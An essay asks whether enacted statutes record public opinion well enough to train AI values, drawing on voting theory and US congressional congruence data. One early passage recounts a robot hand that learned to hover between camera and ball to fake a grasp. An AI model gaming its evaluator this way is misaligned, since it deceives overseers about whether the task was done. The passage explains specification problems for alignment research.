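# Does enacted legislation record public preferences well enough to train AI values?

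## Using statutes to teach an AI what people value

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and within limits that people accept. It involves choosing a system's aims and solving the technical problem of getting the system to pursue them. A handful of companies choose the aims for systems that affect billions of people. Some legal scholars and computer scientists want to take part of that choice away from the companies by having AI systems learn a society's values from its statutes. Their reason is that legislators, unlike AI developers, are elected.

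A *value learner* is a system that infers what people want or approve of from data instead of receiving a fixed list of goals. It would learn from a *legislative corpus*, the collection of enacted statutes, which excludes court opinions and regulations. The obvious weakness of this proposal is that legislatures sometimes pass laws that most people dislike and sometimes fail to pass laws that most people want. A value learner that took every statute as a sign of public approval would absorb those failures. How often they occur is an empirical question that political scientists were studying long before anyone thought of training a model on statutes.

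### How values get into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, from which it picks up attitudes as well as grammar and facts. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. The raters, or AI systems standing in for them, often work from a written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that companies make the key choices in this process with little public input or scrutiny.

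Legal text already appears at several of these points. Training datasets include legislation, case law and patents, and the original version of Anthropic's constitution drew principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A developer could make more use of statutes in any of three ways.

The simplest way to teach a model values from statutes is to give it more of them to imitate, by adding statutes to the training text or repeating the ones already there. But a model that can recite a statute has mainly learned how statutes are worded. Predicting those words doesn't require it to treat a banned act as bad.

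Statutes could also supply labels for the reward model. For example, if a legislature bans using a phone while driving, a developer could turn the ban into a situation (a person is driving), an action (using the phone) and a negative label for the action. The developer would then do the same for thousands of other provisions and train the reward model on the labels. This method explicitly relies on the assumption that people approve of what the legislature enacts.

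The developer could instead draw written principles from statutes. An employment discrimination act, for example, would become an instruction not to help an employer screen applicants by race. Principles are flexible and easy to inspect. But someone has to choose the statutes and decide how broadly to phrase each principle, which gives developers back much of the discretion that the proposal takes from them.

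### Nay's argument

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), a long law-review article that first circulated in 2022, makes the fullest case for learning values from law. It starts from the premise that nobody can write down how good or bad every action would be in every situation. Whatever a developer rewards in training is a stand-in for what people want, and systems exploit the difference. In one experiment, a robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, and a human evaluator judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. A system therefore needs a rich source from which it can generalise to cases nobody foresaw.

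Nay then considers whose values the source should contain. Following one person's wishes is not enough, since that person may want to harm others. Combining everyone's wishes means deciding whose views count, how to measure them and how to merge them, and philosophers and economists have never agreed on a method. Nay therefore argues that the values must come from a source people already accept as legitimate, and that the developers' own beliefs do not qualify.

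Nay gives several reasons why moral philosophy does not qualify either. No ethical theory is precise enough to build from, none has been rigorously tested outside universities, and philosophers have no settled precedents. There is also no procedure for getting a whole society to agree on one theory, or for revising the theory as attitudes change. Companies also have a commercial reason to deploy systems that know the law, because they fear liability. This is a good reason to build systems that *obey* the law, but it has no bearing on whether the law records what people value.

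Nay argues that law is the only authoritative aggregation of people's preferences available. In this view, democracies already have an accepted way to elicit people's views, combine them and update the result, and courts settle disputes about what the result means. Legislators have reason to judge public attitudes correctly because they can lose their seats, and Nay ranks opinion polls second to legislation as evidence of those attitudes. Nay cites the Endangered Species Act as a statute that expresses a view of how people should relate to the natural world, and concludes that "democratically endorsed law" should be the target of alignment, with ethics in a supporting role.

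Nay concedes that law aggregates citizens' preferences imperfectly because it partly reflects "historically contingent political power". Nay also acknowledges that special interests can influence legislation, but maintains that legislation largely reflects what citizens believe.

How much this concession matters depends on whether one is claiming that law is a more legitimate guide for AI than a company's preferences, or that law accurately records what people value. A tax break passed by the proper procedure against the wishes of most voters is valid law, and citizens may have a duty to respect it, but it is poor evidence of what most voters want. A phrase such as "legitimate aggregation of societal values" covers both claims, but the arguments from procedure support only the claim about legitimacy. The claim about accuracy needs evidence about how legislatures behave.

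In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025), Nay restated the case in a shorter and somewhat more guarded form, with the same structure and the same concession about power. Nay now calls public law a lens on society's values rather than the "high-fidelity lens" of the earlier article, but still credits legislation with higher fidelity than polls. Nay says that ethics will have to guide AI systems where the law is silent or prejudiced. Public law also mostly tells people what to avoid, Nay notes, which leaves it unclear how far an AI can learn from it what to pursue on society's behalf. Nay calls for research on giving some laws more weight than others, to allow for historical injustice and for areas of law that change too slowly to express current views. The earlier article had already listed this weighting as an open problem. It is a large gap, because the instruction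 to learn values from law is incomplete without a way to tell which statutes express public values.

Johnston (2023) makes a stronger claim in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, asserting an "essential equivalence" between democratic law and consensus ethics, and wants codified law to be the final arbiter of acceptable behaviour for humans and machines. Johnston concedes that critics of legal systems have a point about bias, corruption and slowness to amend. The equivalence rests on the idea that both law and shared ethics, to be effective, should have the agreement of a significant majority of the people they affect, but a given statute may not have that agreement. The claim is nearly true by definition if it covers only statutes that do, but if it covers all statutes it is a factual claim, for which Johnston offers no measurements. Johnston also defines law broadly enough to include contracts,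 codes of conduct and the rules of households and homeowner associations, so much of what Johnston calls law never went before a legislature.

### Learning from the law and obeying it

Kolt and colleagues, a group of seventeen legal scholars and computer scientists, make a more cautious case for what they call legal alignment. They propose that AI systems comply with legal rules, use methods of legal interpretation to apply vague instructions, and model their relationship to users on legal institutions, such as the duties an agent owes a principal. They favour using the rules mainly because lawmaking in a democracy is at least meant to be transparent and open to the public, while the drafting of a company's specification usually isn't. They describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" on good conduct, necessary but not sufficient, and say that law encodes only a small part of a community's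 values.

Most of this concerns obedience, which requires less of statutes than value learning does. One of their examples is an AI agent that builds a website and has to respect copyright. The agent needs to know what copyright law forbids, whether or not the public likes that law. A value learner would also treat the statute as evidence of how people feel about creative work, and apply what it infers to situations the statute doesn't mention. If publishers obtained stricter terms than the public wanted, an obedient system would follow those terms where they apply, but a value learner would mistake the publishers' preference for everyone's and apply it elsewhere too.

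An AI that obeys the law also runs into problems when the law is bad. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system would refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They leave open what it should do in less blatant cases, such as a tax law that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court. They also warn that AI systems may magnify the biases in existing law as well as reproduce them. Some systems they discuss would "accept" law as a standard for their conduct instead of merely avoiding penalties. Accepting law in this way still differs from learning values from it, because a person can fully accept a statute's authority and think the statute is bad.

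### Whether understanding is enough

Some alignment researchers think that teaching an AI values from statutes addresses the wrong problem. They argue that any very capable AI will have read enough to understand human law and values well enough. They worry that it will not care about them. On this view, adding statutes to the training data would not make an AI care, just as a fraudster who knows the law of fraud better than the victim would not become honest by studying more of it.

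Researchers call this the difference between outer alignment, which means specifying the right objective, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt the objective it was given. Nay draws the same distinction. Learning from statutes is a proposal for outer alignment, and its defenders can fairly reply that both problems need work. But the objection does refute any claim that knowing the law would by itself make an AI safe.

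The accuracy of statutes as a record of human values matters even if teaching a system those values doesn't make it care about them. If developers find a reliable way to make a system care about what they teach it, whatever the statutes get wrong about people's values will become part of what the system cares about, and the better the training works, the more faithfully the system will pursue those errors. If developers never find a way, statutes fail as a source of values, but so does every other source, for the same reason. Even a system that uses its understanding of human values only to predict what people will accept will predict badly if that understanding is wrong.

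### Three ways to measure the match

Political scientists use several measures of how well policy follows opinion. *Congruence* is a match between an outcome and the majority's position, as when a popular bill passes or an unpopular one fails. *Responsiveness* is how much a policy's chance of adoption increases as public support for it rises. *Independent influence* is the effect of one group's preferences on policy when other groups' preferences are held fixed.

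An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two groups, the affluent and everyone else, hold views on 100 bills, and everyone else is numerous enough that their view is always the majority view. Both groups support 40 of the bills and both oppose another 40. Of the remaining 20, the majority alone supports 10 and the affluent alone support 10. Three legislatures consider these bills. The first does exactly what the affluent want. The second is gridlocked and passes a fifth of the bills that the majority supports, whatever the affluent think, and nothing else. The third passes nothing. For simplicity, responsiveness here is the difference in passage rates between bills the majority supports and bills it opposes.

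| | Follows the affluent | Gridlocked | Passes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills passed | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Congruence | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Responsiveness | 80% − 20% = 60 points | 20% − 0% = 20 points | 0 |
| Majority's independent influence | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Statutes with majority support | 40 of 50 | 10 of 10 | none to count |

The legislature that follows the affluent scores highest on congruence and responsiveness, although the majority has no influence over it. It passes exactly the bills that the affluent support, so the majority gets its way on 80 bills only because the two groups agree on them. The legislature that passes nothing still reaches 50 per cent congruence, because half the bills it rejects are unpopular.

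The bottom row matters most for a value learner, because a legislative corpus contains only the bills that passed. The gridlocked legislature scores worse on congruence, but its statutes are more trustworthy because all ten had majority support, though ten is very few to learn from. The affluent-led legislature passes more statutes, but one in five lacked majority support, and the learner can't identify those from their text. Independent influence matters to the learner mainly where groups disagree, because on the 80 bills where they agree, the record is the same whichever group legislators follow.

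### What "well enough" could mean

Whether statutes record public preferences well enough depends on how they are used. If they were an AI's only source of values, they would have to cover the subjects people care about and match public preferences on nearly all of them. Statutes plainly don't cover all those subjects. It is usually legal to lie to a friend or make a child cry, and an AI that took the absence of a statute to mean the public doesn't care would be badly wrong. Neither Nay nor Kolt and colleagues propose using statutes as the only source.

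If developers use statutes alongside surveys, human ratings and ordinary writing, the statutes need only provide some information about public preferences. They do this if a bill is more likely to pass when the majority supports it than when it does not, but developers need a fair idea of how much more likely. They also need to know which people the errors tend to favour. Random errors tend to cancel out over many statutes, but errors that consistently favour the same people will not, and they are harder to correct if the other sources favour those people too.

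The remaining possibility is to use statutes as limits on conduct, which suits both the lower bound of Kolt and colleagues and Nay's observation that public law mostly forbids. An AI under such limits does not have to infer approval from statutes, but the prohibitions still need to be broadly ones people would want, and the important ones need to be there. A prohibition that few people support makes the AI needlessly restrictive, and users will notice. If a popular prohibition never got through the legislature, the AI is free to do something most people object to, and reading the statutes will not reveal the gap.

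## Why laws might follow public opinion, and why they might not

Political scientists and economists have explained in some detail why elected legislators have good reasons to give the public what it wants. They have also explained, in at least as much detail, how legislators who respond to those reasons can still diverge from public opinion.

### The median voter

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) compares a political party to a firm that sells policies for votes. Politicians in this model want only the income, prestige and power of office, and they adopt whatever policies will get them elected. They may still serve the public, just as coal miners who work for wages supply other people with coal.

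Downs places voters on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Each voter has a favourite point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point in either direction, a condition called single-peakedness. Suppose the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, favours 50. If one party offers 50 and the other offers 60, the median voter and everyone further left prefer 50, and together they are a majority. If the other party offers 40 instead, the median voter and everyone further right are a majority for 50. No other position beats 50, so a party that wants to win should move there, and its rival should follow.

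Under the median voter theorem, two parties competing for votes move policy to the point that no majority wants to leave. Statutes would then record that point, which would be very useful to a value learner. But this holds only if there are two parties, policies fall on a single scale, voters turn out whatever the parties offer, and the winners do what they promised.

Hindmoor, in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*, notes that political scientists routinely link the median voter theorem to Downs, but Downs's conclusions were more conditional. Two parties that start at 25 and 75 on a left-right scale of 0 to 100 will meet in the middle if most voters are there. If voters cluster at the two ends instead, a party that moves inwards loses more votes than it gains in the centre, because disgusted supporters stay at home. The parties then stay apart, and policy shifts sharply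 whenever the governing party changes.

Downs's article is associated with the idea that the middle voter rules, but it also explains why that voter might not. If everyone knew everything, a government would give each citizen's preferences the same weight, because each citizen has one vote. But learning about policy takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to do it. That leaves them open to persuasion, which takes money. Parties also need money, and can sell favours to get it. Downs concluded that unequal wealth makes unequal political influence unavoidable.

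### Selection and accountability

Laws can follow public opinion partly because politicians act on their own convictions. Voters tend to elect people who think as they do, and those people then vote as their constituents would have. Political scientists call this selection. It can work even on obscure questions that voters don't follow, since the legislator only needs to share their outlook. But it depends on who runs for office, and legislators are on average older, richer and better educated than the people they represent.

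Accountability works through fear of losing office. A legislator who privately disagrees with the voters still votes as they want, because an opponent could use an unpopular vote in the next campaign. Voters don't have to be paying attention at the time, as long as the legislator thinks someone could alert them later. This fear should constrain legislators far more on abortion than on depreciation schedules for machinery. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from voting records alone, though referendums on laws that legislatures have already passed offer one test.

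The legal scholar Richard McAdams argued that laws carry information about the people they govern because legislators are accountable to voters. *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) begins with the fact that people want approval but often misjudge what others approve of. Legislators have a stronger reason to judge correctly, because they can lose their seats if they are wrong. When they ban something, people can reasonably infer that disapproval of it is more common than they had thought, and may change their behaviour even if nobody enforces the ban. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* gives McAdams's example of a smoking ban. Non-smokers who learn of the ban may become readier to confront smokers, and smokers may expect more confrontation.

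A value learner would be in the onlooker's position, and Nay's case for legislation relies on the same reasoning about what legislators could lose. But McAdams's theory requires only that legislatures be more likely to pass a ban if the public favours it. Someone who reads only the statute also can't tell whether the smoking ban shows that the public dislikes smoking or only that lawmakers now think it harmful.

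### Majorities that go round in a circle

In the discussion so far, legislators have always had a majority position to follow. Suppose instead that three equal blocs of voters disagree about how to use a budget surplus. The first bloc prefers tax cuts to hospitals and hospitals to roads. The second prefers hospitals to roads and roads to tax cuts. The third prefers roads to tax cuts and tax cuts to hospitals. Two blocs out of three prefer tax cuts to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to roads, and two prefer roads to tax cuts. Whichever option the legislature chooses, there is another that two thirds of voters prefer.

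The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They cannot occur on Downs's scale, because voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle option last. In the surplus example, each option comes last for one bloc, so no left-to-right ordering of the three fits every bloc's preferences.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He considered procedures that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, and set conditions that seem hard to reject. The procedure must produce a ranking without cycles from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. No single person's preferences may always determine the result. The collective ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, no procedure meets all of these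 conditions.

Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, think that Arrow's conditions are too demanding. One way to avoid the problem is to let people grade the options instead of only ranking them. The problem also disappears when there are just two options. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) describes Kenneth May's proof that simple majority rule is then the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as treating all voters and both options alike. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons of statutes with polls, since most polls ask whether people support or oppose a bill. But a yes-or-no question can hide a cycle. A poll that offered only tax cuts or hospitals would show a clear majority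 for tax cuts, but it wouldn't show that most people prefer roads to tax cuts.

Cycles can also lead a legislature far from where it started. Suppose three districts share $100 million, with $40 million for the first and $30 million each for the others. The first proposal gives the first district nothing and the other two $31 million each, and those two vote for it. The second gives the first district $1 million, the second $32 million and the third nothing, and the first and second vote for it. The last gives the first district $2 million, the second nothing and the third $1 million, and the first and third vote for it. After three majority votes, every district is worse off than at the start.

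Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that something like this is possible for nearly any policy that varies along more than one dimension. Unless voters' favourite positions happen to balance around one point in every direction, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. The theorem shows where votes could lead, but legislators who look ahead would refuse the second step, and most legislatures have rules that stop endless reconsideration. Gerry Mackie, who re-examined Riker's argument, points to research finding that cycles are uncommon in practice. McKelvey's result matters mostly because it shows how much can depend on who chooses what to vote on next.

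### Control of the agenda

Whoever sets the order of votes on the surplus can choose the outcome, because the option held back until the last vote wins. If the legislature votes first on tax cuts against hospitals, tax cuts win and then lose to roads. If it starts with hospitals against roads, hospitals win and then lose to tax cuts. If it starts with roads against tax cuts, roads win and then lose to hospitals.

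Agenda control can work without a cycle. A committee chair or party leader can decline to schedule a popular bill. They can also offer members a choice between a bad bill and no bill, as the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in the 1970s. Suppose a school district spends $30 million a year and the median voter wants it to spend $50 million. A board that wants to spend much more puts $69 million to a vote, with no amendments allowed. The median voter is $19 million away from the proposal and $20 million away from current spending, and so votes yes. A pollster who asked about the measure would find a majority in favour, and researchers would count it as congruent with public opinion. A value learner that took $69 million as the public's preference would overestimate what the median voter wants by $19 million.

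### Several vetoes

In many countries, several people or bodies can each block a bill. Suppose the median member of the lower house is at 45 on Downs's scale, the median member of the upper house is at 50 and the president is at 65. The public's median is 50 and the existing law is at 60. Both houses would move the law to 50, but the president prefers 60 to 50 and vetoes the bill. No law between 45 and 65 can change, because any move takes it further from either the lower house or the president. Requiring a supermajority has a similar effect within one chamber. Miller points out that such a rule favours existing law. The US Senate has long needed 60 votes out of 100 to end debate on most bills.

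Vetoes create status quo bias, the tendency of a lawmaking system to leave existing law in place even when a majority wants change. For an AI learning values from legislation, this makes new laws scarcer but no less trustworthy, as long as the median voter's position lies between those of the actors with vetoes. Any change that those actors all prefer to the existing law is then one that the median voter prefers too. Old laws can be less trustworthy, because a law that had majority support when it passed may stay in force for decades after losing it, protected by the same vetoes.

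### Packages and traded votes

Legislatures often vote on many things at once, and a package can pass even though every item in it has a majority against it. In an example adapted from Miller, five districts of equal size each elect one member, everyone within a district agrees, and members vote as their districts want.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Result |
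|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar import quota | Against | Against | Against | For | For | Fails 3–2 |
| Port subsidy | Against | Against | For | Against | For | Fails 3–2 |
| Film tax credit | Against | Against | For | For | Against | Fails 3–2 |
| All three together | Against | Against | For | For | For | Passes 3–2 |

If the three provisions are voted on separately, they all fail, and the members for districts 3, 4 and 5 get nothing that their districts want. So they trade votes. The member for district 3 agrees to vote for the sugar quota, the member for district 4 for the port subsidy and the member for district 5 for the film tax credit. Each votes for one provision that the district opposes and gets two that it wants. They can put all three in a single bill so that nobody can back out. The bill passes, although 60 per cent of the public opposes each provision.

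Whether this is a failure of democracy depends on how much people care. If each provision matters equally to every district, districts 3, 4 and 5 each have a net gain of one provision while districts 1 and 2 each lose three, so the losses are twice the gains. But if each provision benefits its supporters three times as much as it harms its opponents, the gains are larger than the losses. The trade then reflects strong feelings that a count of supporters would miss. Both cases would get the same score on measures of congruence.

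Sixty per cent of the public prefers the whole package to nothing, so the act is fair evidence about the package. But if developers break it into provisions to train a value learner, and label each one as something the public approves of, all three labels will be wrong. Elections can package issues in the same way. Miller shows that if voters care equally about the three issues and pick the party they agree with more often, a party that takes the popular side on every issue can lose. In this example, the party against all three provisions would lose 3–2 to the party for all three.

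### Small groups with a lot at stake

Organised interests are businesses, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that try to influence legislation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that some groups can organise much more easily than others, and that being large often makes it harder. Suppose a sugar quota costs each of 100 million households $10 a year, or $1 billion altogether, and brings each of ten producers $80 million. One producer could pay for a $5 million lobbying campaign alone and still expect to profit if it raised the quota's chance of passing by seven percentage points.

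The households have more at stake in total, but no single household has a reason to act. A $5 donation won't change the outcome, and if other people defeat the quota, every household saves $10 whether or not it gave. It makes sense for each household to leave the work to the rest, so nobody does it. Large groups do sometimes organise, usually because they can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as the insurance a union provides.

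Downs had reached a similar conclusion eight years earlier by considering the time and effort it takes to stay informed. People earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on hundreds of things, so they follow policy closely as producers and hardly at all as consumers. He concluded that democratic governments usually favour producers even when consumers outnumber them, and gave tariffs as the notorious example.

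Of all these mechanisms, Olson's is the most serious problem for value learning, because an advantage in organising favours the same kinds of groups in one statute after another. The advantage is limited, since groups often oppose each other, some of them want what the public wants, and front-page coverage can alert the households, though most legislation never gets it.

### How much to expect

In a 2026 essay, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien asks why laws ever follow public opinion when the link can break in so many ways. It is the main essay in a debate that Ryan (2026) introduces in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*. Wlezien separates the public's demand for policy from politicians' supply of it, and asks what each requires.

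On the demand side, people must have preferences about policy, and these are often vague. Someone who tells a pollster that they support a minimum wage of $12 may really want $15, or $11. Combining people's preferences must also not produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People need some idea of what the government already does to know whether they want more of it. Their preferences must then affect their votes, which also depend on the economy, party loyalty and the candidates themselves. On the supply side, politicians must notice what the public wants, have a reason to provide it, and be able to, which takes money, time on the agenda and institutions that let a bill through.

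If each of these seven conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all seven would hold together less than half the time. Wlezien concludes from the existing research that policy does respond to opinion, and surprisingly often given everything that responsiveness requires. The response is clearest on prominent issues and in the general direction of policy. Wlezien argues that policy tends to move with opinion and that exact matches are hard to assess, so Ryan overstates the conclusion by describing it as a surprising amount of congruence. An AI trained on legislation could learn broad trends in public preferences with some confidence, but it would have much less reason to trust any particular clause.

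In a reply to Wlezien, the political theorist Scudder and the empirical political scientist Grillos ask what baseline the surprise is measured against. Zero agreement is the wrong baseline, because politicians and citizens would agree about many things even if politicians never listened. Perfect agreement is wrong too, since a majority may want to take away a minority's rights. They recommend comparing countries, periods and groups instead. Comparisons of laws with polls also can't easily rule out the possibility that the same powerful people shape both what the public says it wants and what the legislature passes.

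### What the data should show

The theories lead to different expectations about the record.

| Theory | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Median voter | Nearly all new laws have majority support, and no group has extra influence once the median voter's view is held fixed |
| Selection | Laws match opinion even on obscure subjects, and change mostly when elections replace legislators |
| Accountability | Laws match opinion best on subjects voters follow, and sitting legislators change their votes when opinion changes |
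| McAdams's signal | People revise their beliefs about what others approve of when a law passes |
| Cycles and agenda control | Outcomes depend on who schedules the votes, and majorities accept laws that they would have amended |
| Several vetoes | Many popular bills fail, few unpopular ones pass, and old laws outlast their support |
| Packages and vote trading | Unpopular provisions survive inside large bills and rarely pass alone |
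| Olson's small groups | Laws depart from majority opinion in favour of concentrated interests, mostly where few people are watching |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a single congruence figure can't distinguish them. If half of all popular bills fail, the cause could be vetoes, a hostile committee chair or a well-funded lobby. The share of unpopular bills that pass is more informative. If vetoes were the only cause, nearly all unpopular bills should fail, whereas a legislature that serves concentrated interests should pass a fair number of them.

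Even that test can miss a lobby that wants nothing to change. An organised group must win at every stage to pass a law but at only one stage to stop it. Small groups with large stakes may therefore have their greatest effect on bills that never become law, which a corpus of enacted laws leaves out.

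## How often laws match majority opinion in surveys

The simplest way to compare laws with public opinion is to take a list of proposals, use surveys to find which ones a majority supported, and count how often the outcome matched. The list has to include proposals that failed, or the count misses those the public wanted but didn't get.

### One hundred and three decisions in Congress

The political scientists Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki counted how often decisions in the US Congress matched majority opinion from 2006 to 2022. They used a national survey that reaches about 20,000 people in odd-numbered years and 60,000 in even-numbered years. Each year its organisers choose five to seven of the most prominent bills before Congress and ask respondents whether they support or oppose them. This produced a list of 103 decisions, nearly all of them on bills, covering subjects including health care,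 taxes, guns, trade and abortion. The questions describe what a bill would do without mentioning a party, so respondents can't simply follow their own party. Earlier studies mostly borrowed questions from media polls, which often described a policy too vaguely to tie it to a particular bill.

A majority of respondents supported 71 per cent of the proposals, and Congress passed 49 per cent of them all. The outcome matched majority opinion for 55 per cent of proposals, made up of popular ones that passed (38 per cent of the total) and unpopular ones that failed (17 per cent). Roughly three quarters of the mismatches were cases of status quo bias, in which a majority supported a proposal that Congress didn't pass.

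The overall rate seems fairly stable. The political scientist Alan Monroe also found 55 per cent for 1980 to 1993, using different questions. When Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki applied their measure to an older collection of polls going back to 1981, congruence mostly stayed between 40 and 60 per cent.

A bill can match majority opinion as a whole even when some of its parts do not. The survey covered the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act both as a package and in parts. Support for the parts ranged from 40 per cent for cutting income tax for people earning more than $500,000 to 80 per cent for cutting it for people earning less. Only 12 per cent of respondents supported every part, but 56 per cent preferred the package to existing law. The act therefore counts as congruent, although most respondents opposed its tax cut for high earners.

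Congress can also use a package to pass a provision that would have trouble passing on its own. In 2014 the House majority attached money for Syrian rebels fighting Islamic State to a general spending bill, although only 19 per cent of the public supported arming them. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki recorded whether Congress adopted a policy, regardless of which bill contained it, so their count includes cases like this when the survey asked about the provision.

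### Where popular bills fail

Of the 103 decisions, 95 needed the approval of both chambers. A majority of the public supported 69 of these bills and opposed 26. The House passed 60 of the popular bills and 13 of the unpopular ones, which gives it a congruence rate of 77 per cent. The Senate passed 37 of the popular bills and 9 of the unpopular ones, for a rate of 57 per cent.

The House's figure is less impressive than it looks, because a majority supported 73 per cent of the 95 bills, and a House that passed all of them would have matched majority opinion that often. The House deserves some credit for the bills' popularity, since its leaders face election every two years and have good reason to fill the agenda with bills that voters like.

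The Senate never voted on most of the popular bills that died there. The House passed 22 bills that never got a Senate vote, and 19 of them had majority public support. The best-known reason is the filibuster, which blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. One party rarely holds the 60 seats needed to overcome it, so most bills need votes from both parties.

Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki tested this explanation on 25 proposals that were popular overall but sharply divided Democratic and Republican voters. More than half passed, but every one that passed after 2011 did so through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills avoid the filibuster and pass with a simple majority. Republicans used it to pass the 2017 tax act, which all 48 Democratic senators opposed, and Democrats used it to pass the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which all 50 Republican senators opposed. Several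 more proposals passed in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats either held the 60 seats needed to end a filibuster or could reach 60 with a few Republican votes.

The filibuster doesn't explain every failure, though. Another 27 proposals were popular and did not divide voters by party, and 44 per cent of those failed too. From 2019 to 2021, when Democrats controlled the House and Republicans controlled the Senate, the House passed bills to require background checks for gun buyers, let the government negotiate drug prices and mandate equal pay for men and women. None passed the Senate, although more than 90 per cent of Democratic voters and 80 per cent of Republican voters supported them. When one party held both chambers, nearly two thirds of these uncontroversial proposals passed, compared with about four in ten when control was split. Agenda control seems to explain this better than a shortage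 of votes, since a Senate leader has little reason to give the other party a popular achievement.

The survey is large enough to estimate opinion state by state, and it shows that bills that are popular nationally almost always have majority support in most states as well. This gives little support to the common criticism that mismatches between laws and majority opinion arise because every state has two senators regardless of population. For example, 53 per cent of respondents nationally opposed Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court in 2018, and opponents were the majority in 60 per cent of the states. The Senate confirmed him because a number of senators voted against the majority view in their own states.

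The obstacles that stop popular bills also stop unpopular ones. Ten proposals were unpopular overall and split voters by party, and nine of them failed. The exception was a 2006 cut in the capital gains tax, which had 48 per cent support and passed through reconciliation. But Congress passed five of the ten proposals that voters of both parties disliked, including the 2008 rescue of Wall Street, a free trade agreement and a military commitment in the Middle East. On foreign policy, outcomes matched majority opinion only 30 per cent of the time.

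Eight of the 26 unpopular bills passed both chambers, so vetoes alone cannot explain the gap between law and opinion. But few of those eight look like favours to a narrow lobby. Many concerned war, diplomacy or a financial crisis, where legislators of both parties may have thought they knew better than the public. Economic policy had the highest congruence of any subject, although Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki point out that only a handful of their bills benefited the wealthy alone. The survey also asked about the most prominent bills, and Olson's concentrated interests would have more opportunity to shape the details of obscure ones.

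### What can be inferred from a bill's passage

The 95 bills can also show how much a bill's passage should raise a value learner's estimate of the probability that the public supports it, which is the most important question for a value learner.

| | Passed both chambers | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in favour | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Majority against | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 43 | 52 | 95 |

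Of the 43 bills that passed, 35 (81 per cent) were popular. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki see this as a strength of the American system, because the laws that survive so many obstacles are mostly ones the public wants. That describes the laws fairly, but 73 per cent of all the bills were already popular before either chamber acted. Passage raised the figure by only eight or nine percentage points, and the rest came from the choice of bills.

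A *likelihood ratio* separates the two. It is how many times more probable an observation is if the majority supports a bill than if it does not. Congress passed 35 of the 69 popular bills, or 51 per cent, and 8 of the 26 unpopular ones, or 31 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the ratio, about 1.65. Before Congress acted, the odds that a bill on this list was popular were 69 to 26, or about 2.65 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 gives the odds that a bill that passed was popular, about 4.4 to 1, which matches the 35 to 8 in the table.

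A bill's passage is weak evidence that most people support it. If a value learner initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to majority support, learning that the bill passed should raise that to 62 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about six independently passed statutes that all support the same conclusion. Statutes on one subject are seldom independent, because the same legislators and lobbies tend to influence all of them.

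The ratio is also uncertain, since it depends on only eight unpopular bills that passed. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9, at which passage would be slight evidence against public support, to about 3.1. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the list includes some proposals several times. Repeal of the Affordable Care Act and an increase in the minimum wage each appear four times, once for each Congress that considered them. At least one of the 43 bills never became law, because President Obama vetoed the repeal that Congress passed in 2015. That bill was popular at the time, and counting it as failed lowers the ratio to 1.60.

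Failure is even less informative than passage. Of the 52 bills that failed, 34 had majority support. If a value learner inferred from the absence of a US law on one of these subjects that the public didn't want one, it would be wrong about two times in three. Failure is slight evidence that a bill was unpopular, since 69 per cent of unpopular bills failed compared with 49 per cent of popular ones. But so many bills on the agenda are popular that most failed bills are popular too.

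The table also shows why a congruence figure needs something to compare it with. Congress matched the majority on 53 of these 95 bills, or 56 per cent. If it had randomly picked 43 bills to pass, it would have matched the majority on about 48 per cent. The public's wishes make some difference to what Congress passes, but not a large one on these bills.

### How policy can respond to opinion and still miss it

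In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with policy across the American states, using 39 policies in areas such as abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. Few surveys interview enough people in every state, so Lax and Phillips used a statistical technique to estimate state opinion from national surveys. They found that a state was considerably more likely to have a policy the more its residents supported it, but that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

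These findings sound contradictory, but responsiveness and congruence measure different things. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, sets out the standard equation:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error

The slope, β, measures responsiveness, or how much policy changes with public opinion. The constant, α, reflects whether there is more or less of a policy than people want across the board. If α is too high or too low, policy can be far from what citizens want even when β is large.

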